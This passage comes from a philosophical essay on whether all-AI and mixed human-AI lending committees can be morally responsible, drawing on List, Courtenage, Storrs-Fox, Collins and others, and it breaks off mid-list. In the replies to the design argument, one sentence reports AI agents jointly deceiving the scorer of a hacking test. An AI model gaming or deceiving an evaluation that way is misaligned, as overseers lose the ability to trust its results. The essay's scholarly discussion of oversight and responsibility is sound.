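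Some philosophers reject the functional case because machines are not conscious. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, gives two replies. The first is that consciousness is not sufficient for responsibility, since young children and people with dementia are conscious and we usually do not blame them. The second is that consciousness does not seem necessary, since people blame and boycott companies that they know are not conscious. The first reply is correct but does little to answer someone who claims only that consciousness is necessary. The second is better evidence of how we blame than of whether we blame correctly, because people who boycott a company may be thinking of the conscious people who run it.

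### Applying the conditions to an all-AI committee

An all-AI committee can fail the condition of moral agency even if each of its members meets it. Under the procedure described so far, the committee checks whether the income is verified and the collateral is adequate. It considers no moral questions, so it makes no moral judgments of its own. This can happen even when members raise ethical concerns. In the consultancies that Shen and colleagues simulated, some AI agents did so and their colleagues ignored them.

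The company can fix this by asking its members a moral question and letting the answer change the outcome. Suppose the company regards a refusal as unfair if and only if the applicant could have repaid the loan and the refusal depended on the applicant's district. Agent A accepts both points, B accepts only that the applicant could have repaid, and C accepts only that the district mattered. Under premise-based voting, the committee judges the refusal unfair, although two of its three members do not. The moral judgment is then the committee's own in the same sense as its judgments about loans. But if the software only records the judgment and the refusal stands, the committee has not responded to it appropriately.

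The knowledge condition raises a different problem. Agents that each check only one part of an application cannot notice that refusals cluster in one part of the city. However, List's condition requires reasonable access to information, and the company's records contain every applicant's address and result. If the committee could query those records and never did, its ignorance is a poor excuse. If the company had denied the committee access to them, the committee would have a better excuse, but the company would not. Forged accounts would excuse both if no reasonable check would have exposed them.

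With randomness switched off, the same application always produces the same vote, but List has since argued that this does not rule out control. To decide whether an AI system has free will, he proposes asking whether there are good explanatory reasons to view it as an intentional agent that can choose between alternatives and controls what it does as a result. Its algorithms can be deterministic and its behaviour predictable. The test applies to the system described as an agent with beliefs and goals, and both options can be open to it at that level even if its circuits could not have behaved differently.

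By this standard, the committee has control over a loan if it can approve or refuse it, its view of the application explains its choice, and the payments office follows its decision. It has no control if the board has told it to refuse every applicant who scores below 600. The lending company is still in control then, because its board chose the score and can change it. So the company may be fit to be held responsible for a refusal even when its committee is not.

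A supplier that can replace the committee's models overnight can change future decisions, but the committee still controls the current ones, just as a loan officer's votes are her own even though her employer can dismiss her. The supplier does control the decisions, however, if it watches each application and adjusts the models to get the result it wants.

### Whether companies are a good model for machines

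In *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) argue that the responsibility of companies cannot teach us anything about the responsibility of machines, because companies consist of human agents and act through them, while AI agents do neither. Bhargava and Velasquez leave open whether machines can be responsible, but think that anyone who believes so should argue for it directly.

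One practical reason for blaming a company, according to Pettit, is that it gives shareholders an incentive to keep a check on managers. Bhargava and Velasquez reply that it is unjust to punish all of a company's members for what some of them did, and that a robot has no members who could respond to such an incentive. The usual objections to blaming companies do not apply to robots either. One is that a fine may hurt innocent people in the company, such as its cleaners, but a robot is not made up of people.

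One of their examples is similar to the credit committee. A racist programmer writes software that approves mortgages in a racist pattern. If he later gives up his racist beliefs, the software will carry on as before. But if all the members of a racist group give up theirs, the group will change because they will start to remove its racist policies.

Bhargava and Velasquez also argue that theories of corporate responsibility fail even for companies. If the people who carried out a harmful corporate act are responsible for it, the company has an excuse, because it could only do what its members made it do. They compare the company to someone whose brain an evil neuroscientist has rewired. If none of the members is responsible, it does not follow that the company is. They imagine a Mafia boss who intends to kill a rival at a wedding. Before he can act, the toddler he is carrying shoots the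 rival with a loaded gun that someone gave the child by accident. The child thinks the gun is a toy. The boss wanted this death and someone close to him caused it, but he did not commit murder, because his intention did not bring it about. A theory of corporate responsibility therefore has to explain how a company's intentions bring about what its members do.

There is such an explanation for the lending company. The payments office sends the money because the committee has approved the loan, and would not have sent it otherwise. Bhargava and Velasquez would answer that the members who supposedly receive the company's orders also give them. This answer is least convincing when premise-based voting results in a loan that every member rejects, because no member wanted to give that order.

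They also object that these theories leave no room for excuses, and they challenge defenders to describe a company that has an excuse for a harmful act that its members' attitudes do not fully explain. The same loan would be an example if the bakery were a front for a fraud and its owner had hidden this so well that no reasonable check would have revealed it. The company would then have the excuse of ignorance for a harmful loan that no member favoured. List's three conditions allow for such cases, because an agent is not responsible for what it does when it lacks knowledge or control.

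The contrast between companies and robots also does not extend to all-AI committees. Such a committee consists of agents and acts through them, as a human committee does, so an inference from one to the other avoids the difference on which Bhargava and Velasquez rely. The practical side of blame carries over less well. Bhargava and Velasquez note that when a court punishes a company, somebody is hurt, usually the shareholders. When the lending company pays a fine, its board and shareholders lose, but the three AI agents, which own no shares, do not. This is a reason to direct sanctions at the company instead of the committee. The committee would also respond to a change in moral views differently from both the mortgage software and a human group. If the agents came to see that district-based refusals are wrong, they could outvote the old policy the next day, but if only their developers came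 to see it, nothing would happen until somebody retrained the agents.

The political theorist Toni Erskine also distinguishes the institutional moral agency of bodies such as states from the synthetic moral agency that a machine might have. On this approach, showing that a ministry is a moral agent does not show that the software it uses is one. An all-AI committee falls under both headings, since it is an institution whose members are machines. The distinction is still useful here because, if human institutions get the relevant capacities from their people, calling the committee an institution does not show that it has those capacities.

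### The argument from design

Most arguments against machine responsibility name a capacity that machines lack, such as emotion or self-reflection, and engineers reply that they will build it into the next generation. Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, avoid this reply by granting that engineers will succeed. They suppose that robots have consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect critically on their values, and argue that this may still not be enough. Their argument runs as follows:

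1. An agent is morally responsible only if it is autonomous, at least to some degree.
2. An agent does not hold a value autonomously if the value is compelled, meaning that the agent cannot shed it and did not arrange this itself.
3. Every robot has some engineered values that it cannot shed.
4. So robots are not autonomous with respect to these values, and this undermines their responsibility for actions rooted in them.

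In the first premise, Hakli and Mäkelä use "autonomous" in the philosophical sense of self-governing, which includes having some control over one's own values and goals. Engineers, by contrast, call a vehicle autonomous when it perceives its surroundings, learns and acts without an operator.

The second premise comes from the philosopher Alfred Mele, who argues that autonomy depends on how an agent came to have its attitudes. In his example, Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours every day and enjoys it. Her colleague Beth has decided after years of reflection that other things matter more to her. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he secretly hires brainwashers, who erase Beth's competing values and give her Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, and when she reflects on her life, she fully endorses it. The two women are psychologically alike in every relevant respect, but Mele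 holds that only Ann is autonomous. If he is right, examining an agent's present capacities cannot show that it is autonomous.

Unlike Beth, a robot had no earlier values for anyone to erase. Mele covers this with a second case, in which a devil creates an agent who has, from the start, values he cannot shed. Mele still regards those values as compelled, even though the devil did not bypass the agent's control over his mental life, since the agent had no such control before he was created.

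Hakli and Mäkelä support the third premise by pointing out that a robot without any goal would do nothing, not even learn. Someone has to give it an initial objective, such as maximising a reward function, which assigns scores to outcomes. This objective guides what the robot learns, even though it may learn to do things that surprise its designers. They contrast this with a man who grows up under a tyrannical father, becomes a mercenary, is slowly overcome by doubts and ends up as a peace activist. The story is believable about a human being, but they ask whether one could even imagine it about a robot.

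An obvious objection is that genes and upbringing determine human values too. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that ordinary upbringing leaves people able to revise what they were taught, while engineering is closer to what the brainwashers did to Beth.

*Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* extends the argument to groups, claiming that if robots cannot be moral agents, they cannot be partly responsible as members of a hybrid agent either. This is plausible because joining a committee gives a member influence but does not change how it acquired its values. So if the argument from design succeeds, the lending company cannot make its AI agents responsible by giving them committee seats. If the argument fails, the claim is no reason to deny that they can be responsible.

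### Replies to the argument from design

The third premise does not fit today's language models very well. Developers use rewards to shape a model during training, but the finished model need not pursue reward, just as someone whose parents praised her for honesty need not be honest for the sake of praise. Training can also produce goals that nobody chose. For example, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to deceive the scorer of their hacking test, although OpenAI had not asked them to.

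Hakli and Mäkelä can reply that, on Mele's account, a compelled value does not have to come from an agent. A goal that arises by accident in training may be as hard to shed as one that an engineer wrote down. But this reply makes it harder to limit the argument to machines. Most people have evolved an aversion to pain and a strong attachment to their children, and few could shed these if they tried. If values that cannot be shed undermine responsibility whatever their source, the argument may also excuse parents who lie to protect their children. Limiting it to values installed by a designer would avoid this result but leave out the unplanned goals of AI agents.

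Hakli and Mäkelä's best reply is probably that responsibility requires enough freedom to revise one's values as a whole, even if a few of them are fixed. This would preserve the difference between the mercenary and a simple robot, but make it a matter of degree. It would also turn the third premise into an empirical claim about particular machines. One could test whether an AI agent that had learned to value profit above fairness would give up that ranking in response to good arguments, and whether the change would last after the conversation ended.

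A lender would want its AI agents' aversion to fraud to survive any argument a borrower might think of, so it would not want that value to be revisable. On Mele's account, the more securely the lender fixes the value, the less responsible the agents seem to be for refusing fraudulent loans. This is odd, because a human officer whose character makes fraud unthinkable to her does not deserve less credit for her honesty. Mele could reply that the officer developed that character herself, but a person lucky enough to be incorruptible from childhood seems no less honest.

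Gudmunsen (2025), in *Designing responsible agents*, rejects the argument more generally, on the grounds that designed agents can be responsible under all the mainstream theories of responsibility. He compares the debate about machines with an older one about "design cases", thought experiments about agents who seem not to be responsible because somebody designed them. He finds that each of the standard replies to these cases allows that machines can be responsible. Some replies constrain the design more tightly than others, so how hard it is to build a responsible agent depends on which reply one accepts.

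On a theory that considers only an agent's present capacities, Beth is as responsible as Ann once the brainwashers have finished, and an AI agent's origins are irrelevant. Its designers would only have to give it the right capacities, such as sensitivity to moral reasons. On a theory that also considers history, they would also have to give it a suitable past, perhaps by letting it form and revise its values over a long period without steering it towards a particular result. A company would not meet that requirement if it trained an agent to reject risky loans and gave it a seat the next day.

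Gudmunsen's conclusion undermines the idea that design as such rules out responsibility, but it is about what designers could do and does not show that anyone has yet built a responsible agent. Hakli and Mäkelä claim less than a summary of their premises suggests. They say they are looking for support for a common intuition about robots rather than settling whether robots can be responsible.

### Why human groups might be exempt

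Companies are artificial too. Founders design them for a purpose, and their charters limit what they may do. If robots are not morally responsible because they are designed, it might seem that companies are not either. Courtenage accepts the argument against robots but tries to show that companies can still be responsible.

Courtenage distinguishes limiting what an agent can do from controlling how it chooses. Suppose X secretly arranges things so that Y can only harm Z, but lets Y choose between stealing Z's money and ruining Z's reputation. Y may still be responsible, because Y may want to do whichever one Y picks. If X instead manipulates Y's mind so that Y cannot conceive of anything except harming Z, Y is not responsible. The philosopher Robert Kane calls this second kind of influence covert nonconstraining control, because the victims act on their own beliefs and desires without knowing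 that somebody else put them there. Courtenage argues that a machine's design controls it in the same way, since the design fixes the desires from which the machine chooses. The lending company's binding score of 600 limits what an agent can do, while a developer who trained its AI agents to want nothing but profit would be controlling how they choose.

The comparison with covert manipulation is inexact because an AI agent can read about the principles its developer trained it to follow, although Courtenage says that a machine is unaware of its design. Beth would be in a better position if someone showed her the dean's instructions, but whether that knowledge would free her depends on whether she could then do anything about her new values.

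Courtenage argues that randomness cannot free machines from their designers' influence, because the designers chose to make them follow the random result. Rewriting their own code would not free them either, because they would judge each change by the standards of the original design. He accepts that a design might be so general that its influence falls below some threshold, though he does not say where that threshold lies. An example is a robot whose goal is to make people happy by being happy itself. Its designers give it only a general definition of happiness, so that it can recognise happy people and learn from them how to achieve the goal.

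Courtenage holds that manipulation excuses an agent from responsibility only if it is total, and that the manipulation of a company is only partial. A company's attitudes supervene on those of its human members, who have free will that the company's design does not control. For example, the directors can adopt an environmental policy because they care about the environment, even if the founders never thought of it. A machine's users and developers also have free will, but they are not parts of the machine, so their freedom is not part of its will.

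Hakli and Mäkelä draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same dependence on members. In their view, members create a group to serve their own purposes, and the group can act only through what they intentionally do. Even when its attitudes differ from theirs, they had reason to set it up that way. They therefore control the group too much for it to be responsible in its own right. Courtenage needs the members' freedom to become the company's, while Hakli and Mäkelä think it remains with the members. Courtenage's view fits better with a long-lived company whose current members did not design it and inherited most of its policies, which they could not easily change. But those members' free will also has less influence on what the company does, which weakens his exemption.

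If Courtenage's view of machines is right, the exemption does not apply to a committee whose members are all machines. The committee's attitudes still supervene on those of its members, but no member has free will that the committee could draw on. Its designers have determined how it combines votes, and other designers have determined its members' preferences.

Combining machines from different developers does not by itself make a committee's choices free. If three developers each supply one member, none of them controls the committee, and it may grant a loan that none of them would have wanted. This looks a little like Courtenage's general design, because nobody has chosen the committee's attitudes in detail. But his answer about randomness applies here too. The committee did not freely choose to grant the loan just because no designer intended it. Combining the members would help only if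 it gave the committee an ability that none of them had alone, such as noticing that a shared value was mistaken and abandoning it. Collecting and counting three votes does not do that. A procedure comes closer if it lets the agents challenge the committee's standing policies and sometimes change them for good reasons.

The exemption is harder to apply to groups that include both humans and AI agents. Suppose one human officer remains on the committee with two AI agents. If manipulation excuses only when it is total, the officer's presence should be enough to make the committee free. But if the two agents are copies that always vote alike, the officer never changes a result. If they disagree about one application in five, the officer decides only those. It would be strange if a person whose vote never mattered could make the committee responsible for everything it did, so the exemption has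 to depend on how much the human members influence the group's attitudes. A company could then gradually lose its fitness to be held responsible as AI agents replaced its human members.

On Courtenage's view, the lending company as a whole can be responsible for the year of unfair refusals, even though the committee that made them cannot. The company's board still consists of people, who set its goals and can dismiss the AI agents, so the company's attitudes depend partly on wills that no engineer designed. This remains true only while the directors exercise their own judgment. If they approve whatever an AI system recommends, the company's decisions depend on machines at every level, and the human wills that allowed it to be responsible no longer affect what it does.

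## Whether a responsible group needs human members

Courtenage holds that a company needs people because they have a free will that no engineer designed. The Oxford philosopher David Storrs-Fox holds instead that it needs them because they understand morality and present-day machines do not. He thinks their position in the company matters too, because a company can employ many people and still have nobody who could make a moral difference to a particular decision.

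### Storrs-Fox's argument

Storrs-Fox, in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* (2024), begins with the scandal in which Britain's National Health Service gave thousands of patients contaminated blood products. Many individuals deserve blame for their own parts in it. But each of them may deserve only a little, because they contributed little, worked under pressure or did not fully understand what was happening. He thinks that only the British state is fully culpable for the whole. If AI agents take over many of the jobs in such a body, it may no longer be culpable for what it does. His argument runs as follows:

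1. An agent is culpable for an act only if it had the capacity to bring moral grasp to bear on that act.
2. AI systems, at least now and in the near future, have no moral grasp.
3. A group has moral grasp through members who have it.
4. So a mixed group is culpable for an act only if humans play an appropriate part in bringing it about.

Moral grasp is the capacity to understand moral considerations, not merely to behave in line with them. The first premise requires that an agent be able to use its moral grasp when it acts, whether or not it does so. A sleepwalker who breaks a neighbour's window fails this requirement, because he knows in general that this is wrong but cannot use that knowledge while asleep. If the lending company's officers could have asked whether their refusals were fair but did not, the company has no excuse.

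Storrs-Fox relies on other recent authors for the second premise and limits it to current and near-future systems, so his conclusion might not hold for later ones.

He illustrates the third premise with Boeing, which he thinks is plausibly culpable for deceiving US regulators about its 737 MAX 8. He argues that Boeing can understand through its members that it has cut too many corners, just as it builds planes through them. It could then act on this by hiring more experienced safety inspectors.

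Members' moral understanding does not automatically affect a group's decisions. If three human loan officers may vote only on income and collateral, their moral understanding has no effect on any loan. So even an all-human group needs people in roles where they can use that understanding. Adding AI agents makes the problem worse because people then fill fewer of the roles.

The argument also needs a stronger third premise than the Boeing example supports. Even if groups can get moral grasp from their members, they may be able to get it in other ways. List claims that different mechanisms can make an agent conversable, which leaves open that a well-organised group could have moral grasp even if none of its members does. A defender of the argument can reply that counting the votes of members who understand nothing will not produce understanding. That reply is less convincing for a group whose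 agents can challenge and revise its policies, though nobody has yet shown that such a group would understand morality either.

### Blaming only the human members

Someone who accepts the argument might still propose blaming the humans in a mixed group as a group of their own. Storrs-Fox replies that in many mixed groups the humans do not form such a group. The left-handed employees of a company are not a group agent, because only the company as a whole coordinates them, and as a group they have no goals or actions of their own. Replacing all the right-handed employees with AI agents would not make the left-handed ones a group agent.

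The reply works well for people scattered around an organisation, but less well when the humans already form a committee. The lending company's board is made up of people, meets separately and makes its own decisions, so it is a group agent. A baker could blame the board for the lending policy, but she might still want to blame the company for refusing her loan, which the board did not do. If only one human officer remains in the company, there is no human group.

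Storrs-Fox thinks that mixed groups can often be responsible for what their AI members do, even when no individual is. He sees this as a reason to require AI agents to act only as members of such groups wherever possible. The proposal depends on knowing which roles the humans must fill, which he promised to explain in a later post. At the Institute for Ethics in AI workshop in 2025, he gave a talk on whether a mixed group can be blameworthy. His website lists a paper on group agency and AI as under review, but the full argument does not seem to have appeared in print.

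### Feeling as a condition of blame

A company may be able to understand morality, but it seems to have no feelings, and some philosophers think this makes it unfit for blame. Amy Sepinwall of the Wharton School argues that we can blame only those who can experience guilt, that guilt requires feelings, and that companies have none. According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Amy Sepinwall on Blame Emotion and the Corporation*, she denies that this leaves companies free to do wrong.

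Stephanie Collins agrees that blame requires feeling but thinks that companies can get it from their members. She starts from machines. Complex machines can in her view meet List and Pettit's three conditions of fitness, yet they are not blameworthy, so the conditions must leave something out. She gives three reasons for thinking that feeling is what they leave out:

- Blameworthiness seems to require the capacity to suffer, which gives punishment its point.
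- Blame is supposed to produce remorse.
- People move from blame to forgiveness by way of feelings.

She therefore adds a fourth condition, "moral self-awareness", a felt awareness that one is doing, has done or will do wrong.

On her account, a company has this awareness when a member is aware, from the company's point of view, that the company has done wrong. The awareness must also fall within the member's role, arise because of that role and occur while the member is performing it. Suppose the lending company's complaints manager reads a baker's letter and realises with dismay that "we" have treated the baker's district unfairly. Her job is to notice such things on the company's behalf, so her awareness is also the company's. If a payments clerk reads about the refusals at home and feels ashamed of his employer, the company does not share his shame. A group made up only of AI systems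 has no member who can have such feelings unless some of those systems are conscious.

A functionalist could reject the starting point by saying that a machine that really met List and Pettit's conditions would be blameworthy, and that present machines aren't blameworthy because they don't yet meet them. Collins's case would then rest on her three reasons, which seem to suit some kinds of blame better than others. If the purpose of blame is to make the wrongdoer suffer, the wrongdoer must be able to suffer. But a company that feels nothing can still give a baker an explanation, her loan and a fairer procedure, if those are what she wants.

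### Companies as zombies

In *Zombies Incorporated*, Leffler objects to Collins by arguing that companies are like philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that function exactly like people but have no experiences. He says companies mimic agents with beliefs and desires but experience nothing, and he thinks real mental states must at least be capable of being experienced.

His main argument is that if companies were agents of the same kind as humans, we would owe them the same kind of moral concern, but we do not. A government may close down or break up a coal company that pollutes too much and spreads misinformation about the climate, but it may not kill or mutilate a person who has done the same amount of damage. *Zombies Incorporated* also uses this contrast against Collins. If companies felt guilt or humiliation through their members, those feelings should matter as much as anyone else's,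 and it would be wrong to punish companies so harshly.

Collins could answer this objection fairly well. When a government breaks up a coal company, its managers survive, and if we have already counted their distress as human distress, we have no reason to count it again as the company's. Killing a person ends all of that person's experiences. So we can treat companies more harshly than people even if companies do feel things through their members. Leffler also objects that the members are still the ones who fundamentally have the experience, which makes it hard to see how the company itself is conscious. This objection is harder to answer, because the complaints manager's role explains why her dismay is about the company but may not explain why it belongs to the company.

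Leffler says that his zombie comparison does little to undermine the moral agency of companies, because functional equivalents of the necessary abilities might be enough for it. When a company lacks even those, he thinks we can still have reason to "bluff" by blaming it anyway, as parents do when they tell a small child that she is responsible for something she could not help. The blame may then push the people who run the company to set up an office that examines and corrects its past conduct. An all-AI committee might never respond to such a bluff unless someone arranged for complaints to affect its decisions.

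An all-AI group might be closer to having feelings than a human one in one respect. List (2018) argues tentatively in *What is it like to be a group agent?* that group agents lack felt experience, drawing on integrated information theory, which links consciousness to how far a system integrates information as a whole. *Zombies Incorporated* quotes a similar suggestion from the philosopher Bryce Huebner, who thinks that experience may require high-bandwidth connections that people cannot have with one another without enormous technological innovation. AI agents can exchange data much faster than people can talk, so this obstacle may be smaller for them, though that does not show that such a group would feel anything.

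### Corporate guilt without feeling

Björnsson and Hess (2017), in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, take seriously the idea that a full moral agent must be capable of guilt and indignation. According to LeBar (2019), they hold that the company itself must have the relevant properties, so its employees' feeling ashamed of it is not enough. They still argue that some actual companies qualify.

Björnsson and Hess describe an attitude by what it does. They argue that moral agency requires only something that does the same things, and that a company's structure can do them. They start with beliefs and desires, using the example of Acme, an imaginary chemicals manufacturer whose staff carry out its plans whatever they personally think of them. They then argue that, on the same approach, companies can have states similar enough to guilt and indignation for moral agency. This argument assumes that the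 approach works for beliefs and desires.

For the lending company, a functional equivalent of guilt would require more than a statement of regret. The company might record the refusals as its own wrongdoing, compensate the bakers and change its procedure even though this costs money. If it apologised but did none of these things, the apology would be insincere.

None of this requires anyone to feel bad, and it may not require humans. Björnsson and Hess say that Acme's members can do their tasks "for any reasons, or no reasons at all". AI agents could record the wrong, calculate the compensation and vote to change the procedure. Some people will find it absurd that a committee of AI agents could be guilty in any sense that matters. Björnsson and Hess acknowledge that some readers may see even their conclusion about companies as a reason to reject functionalism about moral agency.

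Distinguishing kinds of responsibility is one way to reduce the disagreement. In *Blameworthy but Unblamable*, Shoemaker (2019) describes the paradox that companies can produce blameworthy actions but lack the capacities needed to be targets of angry blame. He argues that the paradox disappears once we accept that there is more than one kind of responsibility. If he is right, Sepinwall may be right about anger while Björnsson and Hess are right about much of the rest.

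Piovarchy, in *Attributionist group agent responsibility*, drops the emotional requirement. On his view, a group is blameworthy if it holds objectionable attitudes towards us, which it does if it can deny that certain facts give it moral reasons. If the lending company treats the closure of sound businesses as no reason to reconsider its refusals, the bakers can blame it for that disregard, even if it cannot feel guilty.

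This view may also threaten Storrs-Fox's first premise, since an agent might show disregard for people without being able to understand why they matter. But a credit score that leaves out hardship is not a denial that hardship matters, because the score involves no view about hardship. To distinguish the score from the company, an attributionist has to say what it takes to deny a moral reason, and that may well require a modest form of moral grasp. Feeling therefore seems easier to drop as a general condition of blame than moral grasp does.

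### What would count as evidence of moral grasp

A fluent moral opinion is weak evidence that an AI agent understands morality. In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) imagines an alien called TJ who arrives on Earth, speaks English and interacts with humans, but whose inner workings nobody understands. To find out whether TJ is a moral agent, we would need to know which capacities moral agency requires and whether TJ has them. We would also have to decide whether it would matter if TJ behaved in all the right ways but had a brain made of gummy worms.

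Semler argues that moral agency does not require felt consciousness, so AI systems could in principle be moral agents. But she thinks existing systems, including large language models, fall far short because they lack mental states, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding. Her criteria do not depend on any particular model, but developers have released much more capable models since her thesis of January 2025, so her verdict on existing systems needs checking again.

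If she is right that these systems are not agents, a committee of one human and two AI systems is one person with two tools, and it is not a mixed group by the definitions used so far. Storrs-Fox's problem would remain, because the company would still refuse loans based on the tools' outputs, and one would still have to ask whether the person could have done anything about the refusals.

The lending company could use pairs of imaginary applications to test whether its AI agent responds to moral reasons. In 100 pairs, the two applications differ only in a fact that matters morally, such as whether the applicant's income fell because she reported a fraud at her last workplace. In another 100 pairs, they differ only in wording or the order of the facts. The company asks the agent whether refusing each application would be fair. If the agent grasps moral reasons, its answers should often differ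 within the first kind of pair and hardly ever within the second. The test is more informative if the agent's training did not include moral facts of the kinds tested, but outsiders may find that difficult to establish.

Even if the agent does well, it might not use its understanding when it votes. The company could check by giving it the same applications in its ordinary work, without mentioning fairness, and comparing its votes with its earlier answers.

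Existing experiments do not show whether a responsible group needs human members. In Shen and colleagues' simulated consultancies, some agents raised ethical concerns while others, which had narrow tasks, did not. Human specialists might behave the same way. Researchers could test whether the silent agents were unable to recognize ethical problems or had just overlooked them by showing them the whole proposal and seeing whether they object.

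Evidence that an AI agent has free will would not be enough to show that it is morally responsible. List argues in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) that AI systems and companies can both have free will, for similar reasons, but he treats free will as necessary for moral responsibility, not sufficient. His argument is therefore a better answer to Courtenage than to Storrs-Fox.

*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) rules out machine moral agency. It describes AI systems as the "muscles, sinews and ligaments" of an organisation, which strengthen the people in it while leaving all responsibility with them. One reason it gives is that digital systems are too impermanent, and too entangled with large companies, for anyone to persuade or deter them. That may be a good reason not to rely on punishing machines, but it does not show that they understand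 nothing about morality. Someone about to leave the country for good is also hard to deter, and may still understand morality.

### Where the one human sits

Suppose the lending company automates all its lending except for one officer's job. The AI agents lack moral understanding and feelings, but the officer has both. For a year, the company refuses people loans because of their district, which the officer would recognise as wrong. Storrs-Fox has not said which positions are good enough, but his general condition and Collins's can be applied to five of them.

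| The officer's job | Could her moral grasp bear on the refusals? (Storrs-Fox) | Could she feel, as part of her job, that the company was doing wrong? (Collins) |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the lending policy | Yes, if the policy causes them or she can see the results and change it | Yes, if she answers for the results |
| Judging one premise | Only if the unfairness depends on that premise | Only if her job covers fairness |
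| Holding a veto | Only if she can block refusals as well as loans | Yes, for the decisions she reviews |
| Approving hundreds of decisions an hour | For very few, unless she can see the overall pattern | Yes |
| Auditing afterwards | Only for refusals after the first audit | Yes |

**Setting the policy.** If the officer tells the AI agents to give shops in the district lower scores, her moral grasp could have affected every refusal, including those she never sees. If she tells them only to limit bad loans, and they learn to treat the district as a warning sign, she can correct this only if she sees the results and can change the policy. Semler would probably want more than this. She argues that delegating moral decisions to AI systems is wrong even if their outputs are reliable, because it turns what should be moral actions into mere behaviour.

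An officer who only verifies incomes can do nothing about AI agents that undervalue collateral in the district. The company could instead ask her whether a refusal is fair, which is the premise that matters here, and send it out only if she judges that it is. She would still be judging only one premise.

**Holding a veto.** Companies are likely to see a human veto as a safeguard against bad loans. If a human loan officer can block only loans that the AI agents have approved, she has no power over their refusals. The company might then be culpable for lending to a fraudster, because she could have stopped the loan, but not for turning away honest applicants. Letting her veto refusals too would fix this, provided that someone shows them to her.

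If the officer approves 300 decisions an hour, she has 12 seconds for each. If a proper check takes six minutes, she can make only ten an hour, so 29 of every 30 decisions go through without one. She could have examined any particular refusal but not all of them, and she had no reason to pick out the unfair ones. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) recommends that companies assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene meaningfully. An article on AIhub says that autonomous systems can act before human oversight intercepts them, and lists this speed among the causes of what it calls an "accountability vacuum".

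More time per application would not necessarily help the officer, because each refusal may look reasonable on its own. Suppose that in one hour the AI agents refuse 27 of the 30 applicants from the district and 81 of the 270 from elsewhere. She would learn more from looking for 12 seconds at a screen that showed refusal rates of 90% and 30% than from reading ten files carefully. If she could also stop the refusals while someone investigated, she could apply her moral understanding to all of them even at this speed.

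Suppose the unfair refusals are spread evenly over the year and the officer audits them every three months. A quarter of them will have gone out before her first audit. Her moral understanding could not have affected those, but it can affect the rest if her report can stop them. The company may also be culpable for starting to lend without an earlier check, if a person chose to do that.

Collins's condition gives a different result for the first three months. It requires the capacity to be aware that the company has done wrong, which an auditor can have afterwards. Since Collins thinks machines can meet List and Pettit's other conditions, the company could be blameworthy for the early refusals even though the only person involved could not have prevented them. Someone who finds this implausible has a reason to require moral understanding when the decision is made, as well as feeling at some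 time.

List, and Björnsson and Hess, test whether a company's procedures detect moral reasons, respond to them and correct past wrongs, regardless of who or what carries out the procedures, so neither account has to give the officer a special place. An all-AI company could in principle pass these tests, and a company with a human auditor could fail them if the auditor had no power. In practice, if present AI agents do lack a grasp of morality, the procedures will probably work only if a person holds one of the more effective positions.

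Observers' willingness to blame the officer is poor evidence that she is in such a position. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026) reports experiments on cases where a human and an AI system share responsibility, and introduces them with the example of a bank's lending team that rejects qualified applicants from a protected group. Participants shifted responsibility onto the human. A company could therefore give an officer 300 decisions an hour to review and no useful information, and the public could still blame her for refusals she had no real chance to prevent.

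## How responsibility is divided among the corporation, its machines and humans

The public may blame an officer for refusals she had no real chance to prevent. Sometimes the opposite happens, and everyone in a company deserves so little blame for a serious harm that most of it seems to belong to nobody. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. List adapts a definition from Johannes Himmelreich, on which a gap occurs when three conditions hold:

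1. A "merely minimal agent" does something. This is an entity that can act but that we do not treat as a bearer of responsibility.
2. Nobody else is fully responsible for it.
3. If a normal human being had done it, that person would have been responsible.

List's example, which he takes from Pettit, is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a passenger ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry concluded that the ferry company was very sloppy and had terrible safety procedures. The case meets the first condition because the law did not treat the company as an agent that could bear responsibility. It meets the second because no individual's share of responsibility seemed large enough to match the disaster. It meets the third because a person who ran a ferry that way single-handedly would plainly have been to blame.

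The disaster is better evidence of a gap in legal responsibility than in moral responsibility, because many employees may have deserved more moral blame than a court could establish. But the whole organisation was sloppy, and it is hard to see how any one employee could have been responsible for all of that.

A responsibility gap is different from the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a harm that it is hard to tell who was responsible for what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives the example of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation. Over two years in the 1980s, it gave six patients massive overdoses, which contributed to three of their deaths. The causes included software errors, inadequate testing and poor follow-up of accident reports. One operator had seen so many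 cryptic error messages that she usually ignored them. Someone with complete records might still be able to work out how much blame each person deserved, whereas in a true responsibility gap the people involved deserve too little blame to account for the harm, however complete the records are.

*Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the responsibility gap people associate with AI is an older problem, either the problem of many hands or the question of whether collective agents can be responsible, depending on how we understand the agency of AI systems. This fits the lending company fairly well, though it doesn't solve either problem. If the company's AI agents are tools, one has to find out which people's work went into a decision, but if they are members, one has to ask whether the company can answer for what its members did together.

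### A bad loan that every member opposed

The bakery loan is a good test case because all three committee members reject it. Each member doubts a different requirement, so each requirement passes by two votes to one and the loan is approved. Suppose the bakery then fails, and the baker loses the home she put up as collateral.

Careful lenders also make loans that fail, so the failure alone does not show that anyone did wrong. But the votes showed that this loan was risky. If each member is right about each requirement 80% of the time, the errors are independent, and each requirement had a 50% chance of being met before the vote, regardless of the others, then a two-to-one vote in favor makes it 80% likely that a requirement is met. The loan depends on all three requirements, and the probability that all are met is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. A single lender who knew this and still let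 the baker risk her home would be reckless. The company had the votes in its records, but the members voted separately and never saw one another's ballots.

List argues that helping to cause a corporate act is not enough to make someone responsible for it, since people can contribute unwittingly or under pressure. In his view, members are responsible only to the extent that they played one of three roles:

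- **Enacting.** They carried out the act as knowing, willing and uncoerced managers, officials or representatives.
- **Authorising.** They approved it or allowed it, for instance as directors, owners or regulators.
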